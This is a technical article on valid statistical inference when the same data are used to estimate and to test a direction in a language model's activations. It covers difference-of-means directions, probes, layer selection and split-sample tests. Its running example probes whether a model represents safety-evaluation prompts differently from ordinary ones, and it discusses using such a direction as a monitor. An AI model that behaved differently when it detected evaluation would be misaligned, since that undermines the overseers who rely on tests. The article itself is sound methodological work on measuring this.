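# Valid statistical inference when the same data are used to estimate and to test a direction in a learned representation

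## Learned representations, directions, and the ways data get used twice

Double dipping, or circular analysis, means using the same data to choose or estimate something and then to test it as if the analyst had fixed it in advance. Statisticians have found the practice in neuroscience, genomics and ecology, and it can easily occur in a kind of study that is now common in neural network research. In these studies, a researcher takes the vectors that a trained model assigns to its inputs, looks for a direction that separates two groups of inputs, and tests whether the groups differ along it. If the researcher uses the same inputs to find the direction and to run the test, the result will tend to be significant even when the groups do not differ.

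### The running case

A researcher may want to know whether a language model represents prompts from a safety evaluation differently from prompts that ordinary users type. The researcher collects n prompts of each kind, runs them through the model and records each prompt's activations at one layer. These activations form a vector of d numbers, which is the prompt's representation. In current models d is in the thousands, while n may be 50 or 100. The vectors are x₁, …, xₙ for the evaluation prompts and y₁, …, yₙ for the ordinary prompts, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The same set-up applies to text embeddings, where a model turns each document into one vector and the groups might be court rulings from two decades.

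A direction w is a vector of length one in this d-dimensional space. Projecting a prompt onto w means taking the inner product w·x, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is a single number, the prompt's score, so a question about thousands of dimensions becomes whether one group's scores tend to be higher than the other's. Researchers justify this step by the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model encodes a property such as truthfulness along a direction in its activation space. In *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, researchers estimated a "falsehood direction" and classified claims by their projection onto it.

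The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from the other. The difference-of-means direction is

ŵ = (x̄ − ȳ) / ‖x̄ − ȳ‖

where the double bars give a vector's length and the hat marks w as an estimate from data. Many researchers write their prompts in matched pairs and average the differences within pairs, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026); the arithmetic gives the same vector. Usage is loose, though. The researchers behind *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), who averaged over about 50 pairs per behaviour, point out that people also say "difference of means" for the difference of one single pair. The main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each of the d dimensions so as to predict a prompt's group. Logistic regression is the usual choice, and its weight vector, scaled to length one, is a direction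 too.

Two measures are commonly used to describe how far apart the two groups' scores are. The standardised separation is the difference between the mean scores divided by the within-group standard deviation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses √(½(v₁ + v₂)) as the divisor, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two groups' scores. The AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

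To test whether the gap would persist on a fresh set of prompts, the researcher needs a null hypothesis. The global null holds that the two groups do not differ at all in the representation. The projected null holds only that their means are equal along one direction, so they may differ elsewhere. A p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The type I error rate is how often a test rejects a true null, and it should be 5 per cent for a test that rejects whenever p is below 0.05. Coverage is how often a confidence interval contains the true value, so a 95 per cent interval should contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

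### From prompts to a p-value

The analysis has four stages.

1. Somebody trains the model, usually long before the study and on other text. The researcher may then adapt the representation, by fine-tuning the model or by compressing the d dimensions to a few dozen.
2. The researcher estimates a direction from labelled prompts.
3. The researcher settles what the direction leaves open: which layer to read, at which token of the prompt, which end of the direction counts as "evaluation" (the sign), and above which score to call a prompt an evaluation (the threshold).
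4. The researcher projects a set of prompts onto the direction and computes a test, an AUROC or an interval from the scores.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates a direction at each layer from contrastive prompt pairs, reads the activations at the last token, and computes the AUROC on 100 other prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

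The choices in stage 3 can change the result considerably. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers first read the activations at a newline that the chat template adds to every prompt, then moved to the last token of the text itself. Probe accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93 to 99.2 per cent. They had a reason for the move besides accuracy, since the newline is identical in every prompt and carries only what the model has copied into it. A researcher without such a reason could try both positions and keep the one with higher accuracy.

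### Why the usual test breaks

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) explains that in classical statistics the analyst specifies the hypothesis before seeing the data. A t-test on projected scores likewise assumes that the analyst chose the direction w before seeing the data.

The running case shows what goes wrong when nobody did. Assume the global null, so that the model treats both kinds of prompt alike. For a direction fixed in advance, the gap in mean scores is w·(x̄ − ȳ). Over repeated samples this gap averages zero, sometimes favouring one group and sometimes the other, and the t-test judges the observed gap against that spread. Now put the estimated direction in place of w:

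ŵ·(x̄ − ȳ) = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² / ‖x̄ − ȳ‖ = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖

The gap is now the length of the difference between the two averages, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the averages agree in all d coordinates, which never happens in practice. The evaluation prompts therefore have the higher average in every sample, but the t-test still compares the gap with a distribution centred on zero. This upward bias grows with the ratio of dimensions to prompts, and it is seldom small with thousands of dimensions and a hundred prompts.

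### Where the same data come back in

In the calculation just given, the researcher fitted the direction to the prompts under test. This problem is at least as serious for probes. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) notes that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points perfectly, even if all the points come from one distribution. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) interprets an AUROC of 1.000 from a logistic-regression probe as evidence that the model encodes a distinction without ambiguity. That interpretation holds only if the AUROC was computed on prompts that were not used to fit the probe. The same rule applies to any classifier trained to tell two samples apart. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) tests such a classifier with a rank-sum statistic, which is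 equivalent to the AUROC, and warns against computing it on the classifier's training data. On separate data, the AUROC should be near 0.5 when the two samples come from the same distribution.

Few people now defend scoring a classifier on its own training data, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no case of it in the systems neuroscience literature. Double dipping through tuning is easier to overlook. A researcher can fit ŵ on one set of prompts, test it on another, and still double dip by reporting the layer that did best on the test set. Neufeld and colleagues describe the general form as inference on a winner. The largest of several noisy estimates is the largest partly because its noise was favourable, so it overstates the true value. Choosing the direction's sign on the test set causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the researcher flips the direction whenever its AUROC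 on the test prompts falls below 0.5, no reported AUROC can be below 0.5.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that selecting variables on a full dataset before splitting it can bias the test results. They took brain scans of people who viewed pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks, and used all the scanning runs to select the voxels (the small cubes of brain tissue that a scanner measures) that responded differently between some pair of conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even runs. It identified both the task and the kind of object with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected voxels from independent data instead, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell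 to about 75 per cent. The original selection had therefore inflated the result for the kind of object and produced a spurious one for the task.

Analysts can use the same data twice without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study in which the researchers openly reported choosing their time windows after inspecting the recorded waves. More often, according to the same article, researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months and lose track of which came first.

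The representation itself can also depend on the tested items. Biologists who sequence the RNA of single cells often estimate a hidden variable, such as a cell's stage of development, from the whole table of gene counts, and then test whether each gene varies with it, even though each gene helped to determine it. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) shows that the ordinary p-value does not account for this, because its reference distribution lets the gene's counts vary from sample to sample but keeps the hidden variable fixed, although a new sample would have changed both. A researcher who uses all 2n prompts to compress activations before splitting the prompts does something similar on a smaller scale. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge a mild case in their own comparison of methods, where they used the full dataset to choose which 1,000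 genes to keep.

With language models, the overlap may be in the training text, where the researcher can't see it. Benchmark questions leak into that text, and *Excess Separability* (2026) probes a model's activations for traces of the leak. In the running case, suppose the model saw the evaluation prompts during training but not the ordinary ones. A direction could then separate the groups by familiarity. Splitting the 2n prompts would not expose this, because the evaluation prompts on both sides of the split would be familiar.

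Finally, the test prompts may be near copies of the prompts used to estimate the direction. Evaluation prompts often come from a template with a few words changed, and a direction that captures the template will do well on every version of it. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses the term pseudoreplication for treating observations as independent when they are not. One effect is to inflate the sample size. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of ten participants, each measured twice. A correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level when the data are correctly treated as ten units, but only 0.44 when they are counted as twenty.

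Near copies also leak information across a split. *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results* (2023) examines this problem in brain scans, which are distinctive enough to identify the person they came from. Accuracy in diagnosing fibromyalgia was 61 per cent in a sound analysis and 86 per cent in one that let the classifier exploit this distinctiveness. A group split guards against such leakage by keeping related items on the same side. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) uses group splits and redoes the preprocessing within each one.

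### How the problem got its name

Statisticians knew about this problem long before it was called "double dipping". Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, warned that when the same data influence the choice of a model and supply its estimates, the estimated sampling variances no longer directly indicate reliability. Moran in 1973 and Cox in 1975 worked on a remedy, which was to split the data into independent parts. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (2020) restates Cox's example: draw a sample from each of several populations, split every sample in two, pick the population with the largest mean in the first portions, and test only that population on its second portion. The term "double dipping" appears in the title of a 2007 conference abstract by Baker, Simmons, Bellgowan and Kriegeskorte, who made it widely known with their 2009 article in *Nature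 Neuroscience*. In the same year, Vul and colleagues criticized suspiciously high correlations in brain-imaging studies of emotion and personality, and called the error "non-independence". *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) notes that it is also called "data snooping". After a heated exchange, five participants from different sides, including Kriegeskorte and Lindquist, answered a common list of questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010). They reported little controversy over the mechanism but disagreed about which practices it affects and how badly.

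### Describing a sample and claiming something about new prompts

Researchers can still compute a separation on the prompts that produced the direction. The statement "the two classes in these 2n prompts lie 1.5 standard deviations apart along ŵ" describes only those 2n vectors and can be checked by calculation. The standardised separation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* is such a description. It measures how cleanly the projected training activations divide. Researchers need to split the data to claim that the model represents evaluations differently, because that claim also covers prompts nobody has run yet. They also need a split for a p-value or a confidence interval, since both refer to what other samples would give.

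The participants in the 2010 exchange disagreed about what selected data can still be used for. Nichols thought it essential to plot the data at the peak voxel, to check that an outlier had not produced the result. Poldrack would use such data to learn the general nature of an effect, but never its strength. Vul trusted only information independent of the selected effect. He considered even the scatter around that effect suspect, because selection makes it look smaller than it is. Makin and Orban de Xivry consider exploratory analysis legitimate if researchers label it as such. In their view, it can justify a follow-up study with analyses specified in advance, but it cannot support a strong conclusion alone.

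Which prompts count as new depends on the claim. For brain scans, Lindquist argued that splitting one person's data is enough for a conclusion about that person, but a conclusion about people in general requires different people on the two sides of the split. Similarly, in the running example, a random split of prompts from one benchmark can support a claim about further prompts from that benchmark. A claim about safety evaluations in general requires test prompts from evaluations that were not used to determine the direction.

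## Theory: how much separation appears when there is none

In the simplest form of the global null, both groups of n prompts come from the same d-dimensional normal distribution, N(0, σ²I), with variance σ² in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions. The groups differ only by chance, so a large separation along ŵ is an error of the method, and a few lines of algebra give its size.

### From two averages to a t-statistic of 64

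The average of n prompts has variance σ²/n in each dimension, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. In any one dimension the averages therefore differ by roughly σ√(2/n), or 0.14σ when n is 100. That is small, but there are d such differences. The in-sample gap along ŵ equals the length of x̄ − ȳ, as the previous section showed, and the squared length is the sum of the d squared differences:

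E‖x̄ − ȳ‖² = 2σ²d/n

Here E means the average over repeated samples. With thousands of dimensions, this sum hardly varies from sample to sample, so the gap is almost always close to σ√(2d/n).

The spread within each group does not grow with the gap. In normal data, the prompts' deviations from their own group's average are independent of the averages, and so of ŵ. Their standard deviation along ŵ is therefore σ, the same as along a fixed direction. Dividing the gap by σ gives a standardised separation of about √(2d/n), and dividing it by its standard error, σ√(2/n), gives a t-statistic of about √d.

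For n = 100 and d = 4096, the separation is about 9 standard deviations and t is about 64. In 95 per cent of samples, t lies between about 58 and 71. A t-test at the 5 per cent level rejects when t exceeds 1.97, so it rejects the true null practically every time. Two normal groups that lie s standard deviations apart have an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here that is Φ(6.4), which is within one part in ten billion of 1. On new prompts the AUROC averages 0.5, and with 100 new prompts of each kind, chance alone moves it between about 0.42 and 0.58.

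The inflation comes from each prompt's contribution to its own average. An evaluation prompt xᵢ makes up 1/n of x̄. Its inner product with itself is about σ²d, or 4096σ², whereas its inner product with an unrelated prompt averages zero and is typically about 64σ² in magnitude. Its share of x̄ therefore raises its score by about 4.5 standard deviations, and each ordinary prompt's share of its own average lowers its score by the same amount. A held-out prompt is in neither average, so its score is not shifted.

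Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) show the same effect with a trained classifier in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*. They drew two samples of 50 from one 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and projected them onto a direction found by distance weighted discrimination, a linear classifier similar to a support vector machine. The samples looked very well separated. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier, the arbitrary new groups looked just as well separated. For the difference-of-means direction, samples of this size and dimension give a separation of about 6.3 and a t of about 32.

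Collecting more prompts does not fix the test. The gap and its standard error both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so n cancels out of t. The figures below are for d = 4096.

| Prompts per group | Standardised separation | t-statistic | In-sample AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8 | 64 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 64 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 64 | 0.979 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 64 | 0.739 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 64 | 0.580 |

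The last rows are arguably the most misleading. A separation of 0.29 with a t of 64 looks like a small difference established beyond doubt, and even a reader who knows that tiny samples exaggerate effects would see no reason to question it.

Estimating and testing a direction on the same data also inflates the type I error rate when there are only a few dimensions. In one dimension, the rate is the correct 5 per cent, because the direction is only a choice of sign, which a two-sided test ignores. With n = 100, it rises to about 15 per cent in two dimensions, 57 per cent in five and 95 per cent in ten.

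Normality matters little for the size of the gap, since the formula for the average squared length requires only independent prompts with finite variance. Independence matters more, because if every prompt appears in m near-identical versions and the researcher counts them all as separate prompts, t under the null rises to about √(dm). With five versions of each prompt, t would rise from 64 to about 143.

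### Activations that do not fill their dimensions

Real activations do not have equal variance in every dimension. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each group, and let its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, be the total variance. The average squared gap becomes 2·trace(Σ)/n. The spread along ŵ changes too. Chance differences between averages are largest where the variance is largest, so ŵ leans towards the high-variance directions, and the within-group variance along it is about trace(Σ²)/trace(Σ). Dividing one by the other gives

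t² ≈ (trace Σ)² / trace(Σ²)

which is the effective dimension. It equals d when all directions carry equal variance and 1 when a single direction carries everything. The null t is thus about the square root of the effective dimension, and the standardised separation is about √(2 × effective dimension / n).

The effective dimension can be far below d. If half the variance lies in one direction and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 4,095, the effective dimension is only 4. Its square root is a typical value for t, but this approximation is rough when the effective dimension is so small. In this example t seldom falls below 2, so the test still rejects a true null in most samples.

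Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the effective dimension (there called the participation ratio) in six language models. The table gives the final-layer values and the null t that follows from each.

| Model | Width d | Effective dimension | √d | Null t from effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 28 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 32 | 1.1 |
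| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 23 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 31 | 32 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 60 | 4.4 |

For most of these models, the error is much smaller than the width suggests, but still large enough to invalidate the test. A t of 4.4 with 100 prompts per group corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002. However, Quemy computed the values over tokens of Wikipedia text, and the running case needs the covariance among prompts of one kind, with one vector per prompt. That covariance could be narrower or broader.

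The effective dimension also varies widely between layers and between models of the same size. In the middle layers of the three Qwen models, Quemy found values of 1.02 to 1.09. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several models of GPT-2 small's size from scratch and found about 10 in the middle of the network and 70 or more at the last layer, compared with 1.4 at the last layer of GPT-2 small itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links the extreme cases to a few outlier dimensions with very large values. Some activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models of this kind one or two principal components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance at the affected depths. In Llama-3-8B the largest activations are 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for that much variance at every depth. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) similarly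 finds that what a single layer adds to Llama's activations clusters in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension of about 16 for three text-embedding models with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. With 100 documents per group, that gives a t of about 4 and a separation of about 0.57 when the groups do not differ. In all three models, 17 or 18 components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. Such an abrupt cut-off at the same place in models of different sizes suggests that the effective dimension may depend as much on the choice of sentences as on the models.

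A layer with an effective dimension near 1 largely protects the researcher from false positives, because ŵ then nearly always points along the one dominant direction, as if it had been fixed in advance. But a real difference in other directions will barely show up. The dominant direction may also have little to do with what the model computes. Quemy found that in GPT-2 small, pushing activations along the top variance directions changed the model's next-word predictions about a fifth as much as pushing them along random directions.

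Many researchers standardise each dimension before estimating a direction, which stops outlier dimensions from dominating but brings the error back. After standardising, the effective dimension is d/(1 + (d − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between pairs of dimensions. With d = 4096 and r² = 0.01 (a typical correlation of 0.1), the effective dimension is about 98 and the null t is about 10.

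A researcher also cannot reliably estimate the effective dimension from a hundred prompts. Vera (2026) computed it from 200 items per condition in *Intention Collapse* and points out that an estimate from N items cannot exceed N − 1. The estimate is too low even when it is well below that limit. If the variance were equal in all 4,096 dimensions, 200 prompts would give an estimate of about 191, and the researcher would expect a null t of 14 instead of 64.

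Matched pairs have the same problem. If a researcher averages the within-pair differences and runs a paired t-test along the mean difference, the same algebra applies to the covariance of the differences, and t is about the square root of their effective dimension. Pairing cancels whatever the two prompts share. If that includes the dominant directions, the differences could well have a higher effective dimension than the activations.

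### When there is a real gap as well

Now let the two populations have different means, with a true separation of Δ standard deviations, and return to equal variances. The chance differences are independent of the true one, so the squares add:

(in-sample separation)² ≈ Δ² + 2d/n

With n = 100, d = 4096 and a true separation of 1, the in-sample separation is about 9.10, against 9.05 when there is no true difference. The corresponding t-statistics are 64.4 and 64.0, so a researcher has no practical way to tell the two cases apart from either number. The estimated direction is also poor, with a cosine of about 0.11 to the true one. For a true separation of 3, the in-sample separation rises to only 9.5 and the cosine to 0.31. The true separation outweighs the noise only when n exceeds 2d/Δ², which for a separation of 1 means more than 8,192 prompts per group.

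The same noise term enters any measure that uses the squared length of the mean difference. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) study when steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, will change the model's behaviour as intended. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the two groups' total variances. They compute it on the same half of the data that produced the direction. For independent groups, the noise term adds 1/n to this ratio whatever the dimension, so a concept that the model does not represent at all would score about 0.02 with 50 items per group. Matched pairs usually reduce the noise term because their shared content cancels, and corrected distance estimates subtract it.

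This does not undermine the main finding of Bhattarai and Alhanai, a correlation of 0.76 between the ratio and steerability across six models and 38 datasets, because they measured steerability on the other half of the data. They also found that, in synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. But if the noise in the two groups is independent, the squared cosine is about 1 − 1/(n × ratio), which always rises with the ratio at a fixed sample size, so a high correlation was to be expected from the arithmetic alone.

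### Probes can fit any labels

A trained probe can separate the groups further than the difference-of-means direction, which does not depend on how the prompts scatter around their averages. Suppose the 2n prompts number no more than d + 1. The probe has d weights and a constant, so requiring its output to be exactly +1 for each evaluation prompt and −1 for each ordinary one gives at most d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. These equations have a solution as long as the points are in general position, meaning roughly that they do not line up by coincidence. All the prompts in a group then get the same score, so the within-group standard deviation is zero and the standardised separation is infinite, however the prompts are labelled.

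Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split N points in general position in

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points with two labels. Up to N = d + 1 the two counts agree, so every labelling is linearly separable. At N = 2(d + 1), exactly half of them are. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 prompts, and it has an even chance of fitting coin-flip labels perfectly on 8,194. Standardising the activations first makes no difference, since linear separability survives any one-to-one affine map, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*.

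A low effective dimension does not prevent chance separation, because Cover's count depends on the number of directions with any variance, however small. A penalty on large weights does restrain a probe, because the probe needs a very large weight to exploit a direction of tiny variance. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution on separable data, because scaling up the weights of a separating probe always reduces the loss further.

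Studies in this range are common. *Beyond Language* (2026) trains its probes on about 54 samples for each form of a problem, in models with 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions, so it adds a penalty against what it calls extreme overfitting risk. Vera concatenates the activations of several layers into tens of thousands of features for 200 items, trains on 60 per cent of them, and reports large differences between training and test AUROC in several conditions.

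Gao and colleagues checked how often real training data are separable. For six datasets and each of 28 layers, they standardised the activations and trained a linear support vector machine at three settings that penalise training errors heavily. At least one setting left no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer (90.5 per cent), and they counted these as separable. A perceptron, which uses a simpler training rule, reached zero errors in 144. Beside these counts, the table gives the held-out accuracy of their ridge-penalised probes at the layer that did best in validation, as a range over the six models they tested.

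| Dataset | Layers with zero training error (of 28) | Perceptron | Held-out accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 28 | 28 | 89.6–96.5 |
| STSA | 26 | 25 | 93.2–94.8 |
| Cities | 26 | 25 | 98.8–99.9 |
| HateXplain | 26 | 23 | 74.1–79.0 |
| Common | 24 | 23 | 71.6–74.6 |
| CounterFact | 22 | 20 | 80.0–90.9 |

The labels here are real, so part of the separability reflects something the models do represent, but the count alone does not show how much. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, the classes were perfectly separable at 26 layers, yet no probe exceeded 79 per cent accuracy on new items. On Cities, the classes were separable at the same number of layers, and held-out accuracy was almost perfect. Training error therefore gives almost no help in telling these two kinds of dataset apart. Gao and colleagues call the check a diagnostic and not a certificate, because the training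 algorithm often warned that it had not converged. Such failures would tend to make the count too low, since a boundary with no errors does separate the points.

### The best of many layers

Similar arithmetic gives the error from choosing a layer by its test score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries information about the two groups, and a researcher scores each layer's direction on 100 held-out prompts. Each layer's accuracy then averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 32 independent normal values averages about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer's accuracy will be about 0.60. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one layer reaches 59 correct answers, which would be significant at the 5 per cent level for a layer chosen in advance.

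This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Trying five token positions at each layer makes 160 candidates and raises the expected best accuracy only to about 0.63. Unlike the t-statistic of 64, the bias shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 test prompts the best of 32 layers would average about 0.53. Choosing among a few dozen layers is a modest source of error compared with fitting a direction in thousands of dimensions, but it can easily account for a reported accuracy of 0.60.

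Correlation between layers makes the bias smaller. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers share most of their content and their probes tend to misjudge the same prompts. If all 32 layers gave identical answers, the expected best accuracy would be 0.50. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75 in their accuracies, the excess would halve, to about 0.55. Accuracies in real models are also correlated across layers. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes hidden states for the capabilities that a task requires, one probe's validation accuracy stays at exactly 0.9875 over about eight consecutive layers. That probe is close to perfect accuracy, which leaves little room for variation, so neighbouring layers may agree less at chance level.

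Choosing among attention heads creates the same problem as choosing among layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares how 1,024 attention heads in a language model arrange demographic groups with how survey data arrange them. To estimate the highest correlation expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the survey labels 2,000 times, each time recomputing all 1,024 correlations and keeping the highest. These highest correlations averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group, with 95th percentiles of 0.34 to 0.46. With the real labels, the best head exceeded the 95th percentile for every type, but a correlation of 0.3 would have been consistent with chance.

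The choice distorts a result less when the signal is strong. Neufeld and colleagues point out that when one candidate is clearly the best, it wins in nearly every sample, so choosing it is almost the same as fixing it in advance, and ordinary confidence intervals come close to their nominal coverage. The bias is worst when all the candidates are near chance, because noise then decides the winner.

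## Theory: what a held-out split makes valid, and for which question

A researcher can avoid the false t-statistic of 64 by dividing the prompts at random into two halves, estimating ŵ on the training half and projecting only the test half. Once the training half is fixed, ŵ is a fixed list of d numbers, and if the test prompts are independent of the training prompts, fixing ŵ does not change their distribution. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the population means of the evaluation prompts and the ordinary prompts. Given ŵ, the test scores are independent draws with means ŵ·μ₁ and ŵ·μ₂, so an ordinary t-test can compare them. If the two means are equal, the test rejects 5 per cent of the time. Under the global null they are equal for every possible training half, so the rate is also 5 per cent on average over all training halves. Statisticians call this argument conditioning on the training half.

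The test is valid however the researcher found ŵ, as long as the search used only the training half. ŵ can be a difference of means, a probe that overfits badly, or the best direction from a search over 32 layers. A poor direction lowers the test's power but does not make it invalid. The same reasoning applies to accuracy. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) points out that a trained classifier's errors on held-out items are independent Bernoulli variables, conditional on the training half.

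The argument fails if near copies of a prompt appear on both sides of the split or together in the test half. The scores must also be roughly normal or numerous enough for the t-test to be accurate.

A researcher who draws the direction at random, without looking at the data, does not need a split. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, project both groups onto k random directions and apply Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several dimensions. For normal data the test is exact given the projection. But a random direction contains no information about the groups, so in 4,096 dimensions a single one typically picks up about 1/64 of the true gap between the group means.

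### What a rejection supports

The split-sample test has the null hypothesis ŵ·δ = 0, where δ = μ₁ − μ₂ is the true difference in means and ŵ is the direction estimated from this particular training half. Rejecting it is evidence that the population means differ along ŵ, and therefore also evidence against the global null, δ = 0. Failing to reject is only weak evidence for the global null, because ŵ may be nearly orthogonal to δ even when δ is not zero.

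The confidence interval likewise covers ŵ·δ. Two researchers who split the same prompts differently get different directions, and so intervals for different quantities.

Neither interval is meant to cover the gap along the ideal direction. The gap along a unit vector cannot exceed the length of δ, and equals it only if the vector points along δ, so the held-out gap underestimates that length on average. The in-sample gap overestimates it. With 50 training and 50 test prompts per group, 4,096 dimensions of unit variance and a δ of length 1, the held-out 95 per cent interval contains 1 in fewer than one sample in 100. Its lower end is still a valid lower limit for the length of δ, because ŵ·δ cannot exceed that length.

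Sometimes the narrow claim is the one the researcher wants. If ŵ will be used as a monitor to flag evaluation prompts, the test applies to the same vector that will be used, and its distance from an ideal direction matters only if it reduces performance. The narrow claim is not enough if the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about a direction that exists independently of the sample.

### Equal everywhere, or equal along one direction

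Zhang, Lei and Roeder (2024), in *Adaptive Projected Two-Sample Comparisons for Single-Cell Gene Expression Data*, work out when this difference matters. They compare the global null, δ = 0, with the projected null, δ·u = 0, for a direction u that is a property of the population. Their main example is the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. The researcher has only an estimate û, and it is tempting to plug it in and proceed as if it were u. Even when û comes from separate data, the estimated gap differs from the target δ·u by three terms:

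(x̄ − ȳ)·û − δ·u = (x̄ − ȳ − δ)·u + (x̄ − ȳ − δ)·(û − u) + δ·(û − u)

Here x̄ and ȳ are averages over the test half. The term (x̄ − ȳ − δ)·u is sampling noise, which the t-test's standard error already accounts for. The product of the two estimation errors is usually much smaller than that. The remaining term, δ·(û − u), is the error in the direction multiplied by the real difference between the groups.

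Under the global null, δ is zero, so this last term vanishes however inaccurate û is. Under the projected null, the groups may differ in directions perpendicular to u, and an estimate that tilts slightly towards δ picks up some of that difference. In high dimensions, the error in a principal component usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so it can exceed the sampling noise the test allows for.

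Suppose δ has length 1 and is perpendicular to u, and û tilts towards δ by 0.1. The gap along û is then 0.1. With 1,000 test prompts per group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.045 and the expected t is about 2.2. The test will often reject, which is correct for û but wrong for u, because the gap along u is zero. Adding test prompts without improving û makes this error more frequent.

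Zhang and colleagues simulated the plug-in statistic with groups of 500 and 250 in 100 dimensions. Its distribution was close to standard normal when the two means were equal, but far more spread out when the means differed only in directions perpendicular to the first component, because the tilt of û changes from sample to sample.

In the running case, whether the model treats evaluation prompts differently at all is a question about the global null, and a plain split is enough to test it. Whether evaluation prompts differ from ordinary ones along the model's truthfulness direction is a question about a projected null. The t-test is still enough if the researcher means the truthfulness vector in hand, but if they mean the direction that this vector estimates, they also have to account for the error in the vector.

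### Correcting for the error in the direction

For principal components, Zhang and colleagues estimate δ·(û − u) and remove it using an influence function, which describes how much an estimate moves when the data shift slightly. A principal component depends on the data through the covariance matrix, so an error in the estimated covariance Σ̂ tilts û by a predictable amount. The correction for the first component has three steps.

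1. On the training part, the researcher computes the group means, Σ̂, its first component û and the variance λ̂ along û. From these comes a vector s = (λ̂I − Σ̂)⁺(μ̂₁ − μ̂₂), where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, an inverse that skips directions in which no inverse exists. The vector s records how strongly each kind of tilt would matter, given the difference between the means.
2. For each test item x, with μ̂ the training mean of its own group, the researcher computes φ(x) = [s·(x − μ̂)] × [(x − μ̂)·û] − s·Σ̂û.
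3. The researcher averages φ over the test items and adds the result to the plug-in gap.

The average of φ compares the covariance of the test items with the training covariance that produced û. If error in the training covariance tilted û towards the mean difference, this average approximately cancels the unwanted term. The corrected estimate of δ·u is approximately normal, and its confidence interval is valid as long as the standard error includes the noise in the correction. If the estimated means are equal, s is zero and the correction disappears, which fits the finding that testing the global null needs no correction.

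The method requires both groups to have the same covariance matrix. The first component must also have clearly more variance than the second, since otherwise the data barely determine which direction comes first. The errors in the estimated means and covariance must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which plain averages do not achieve when the dimension grows faster than √n. With unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, the average of 100 prompts lies about 6.4 from the true mean, while 100^(−1/4) is about 0.32.

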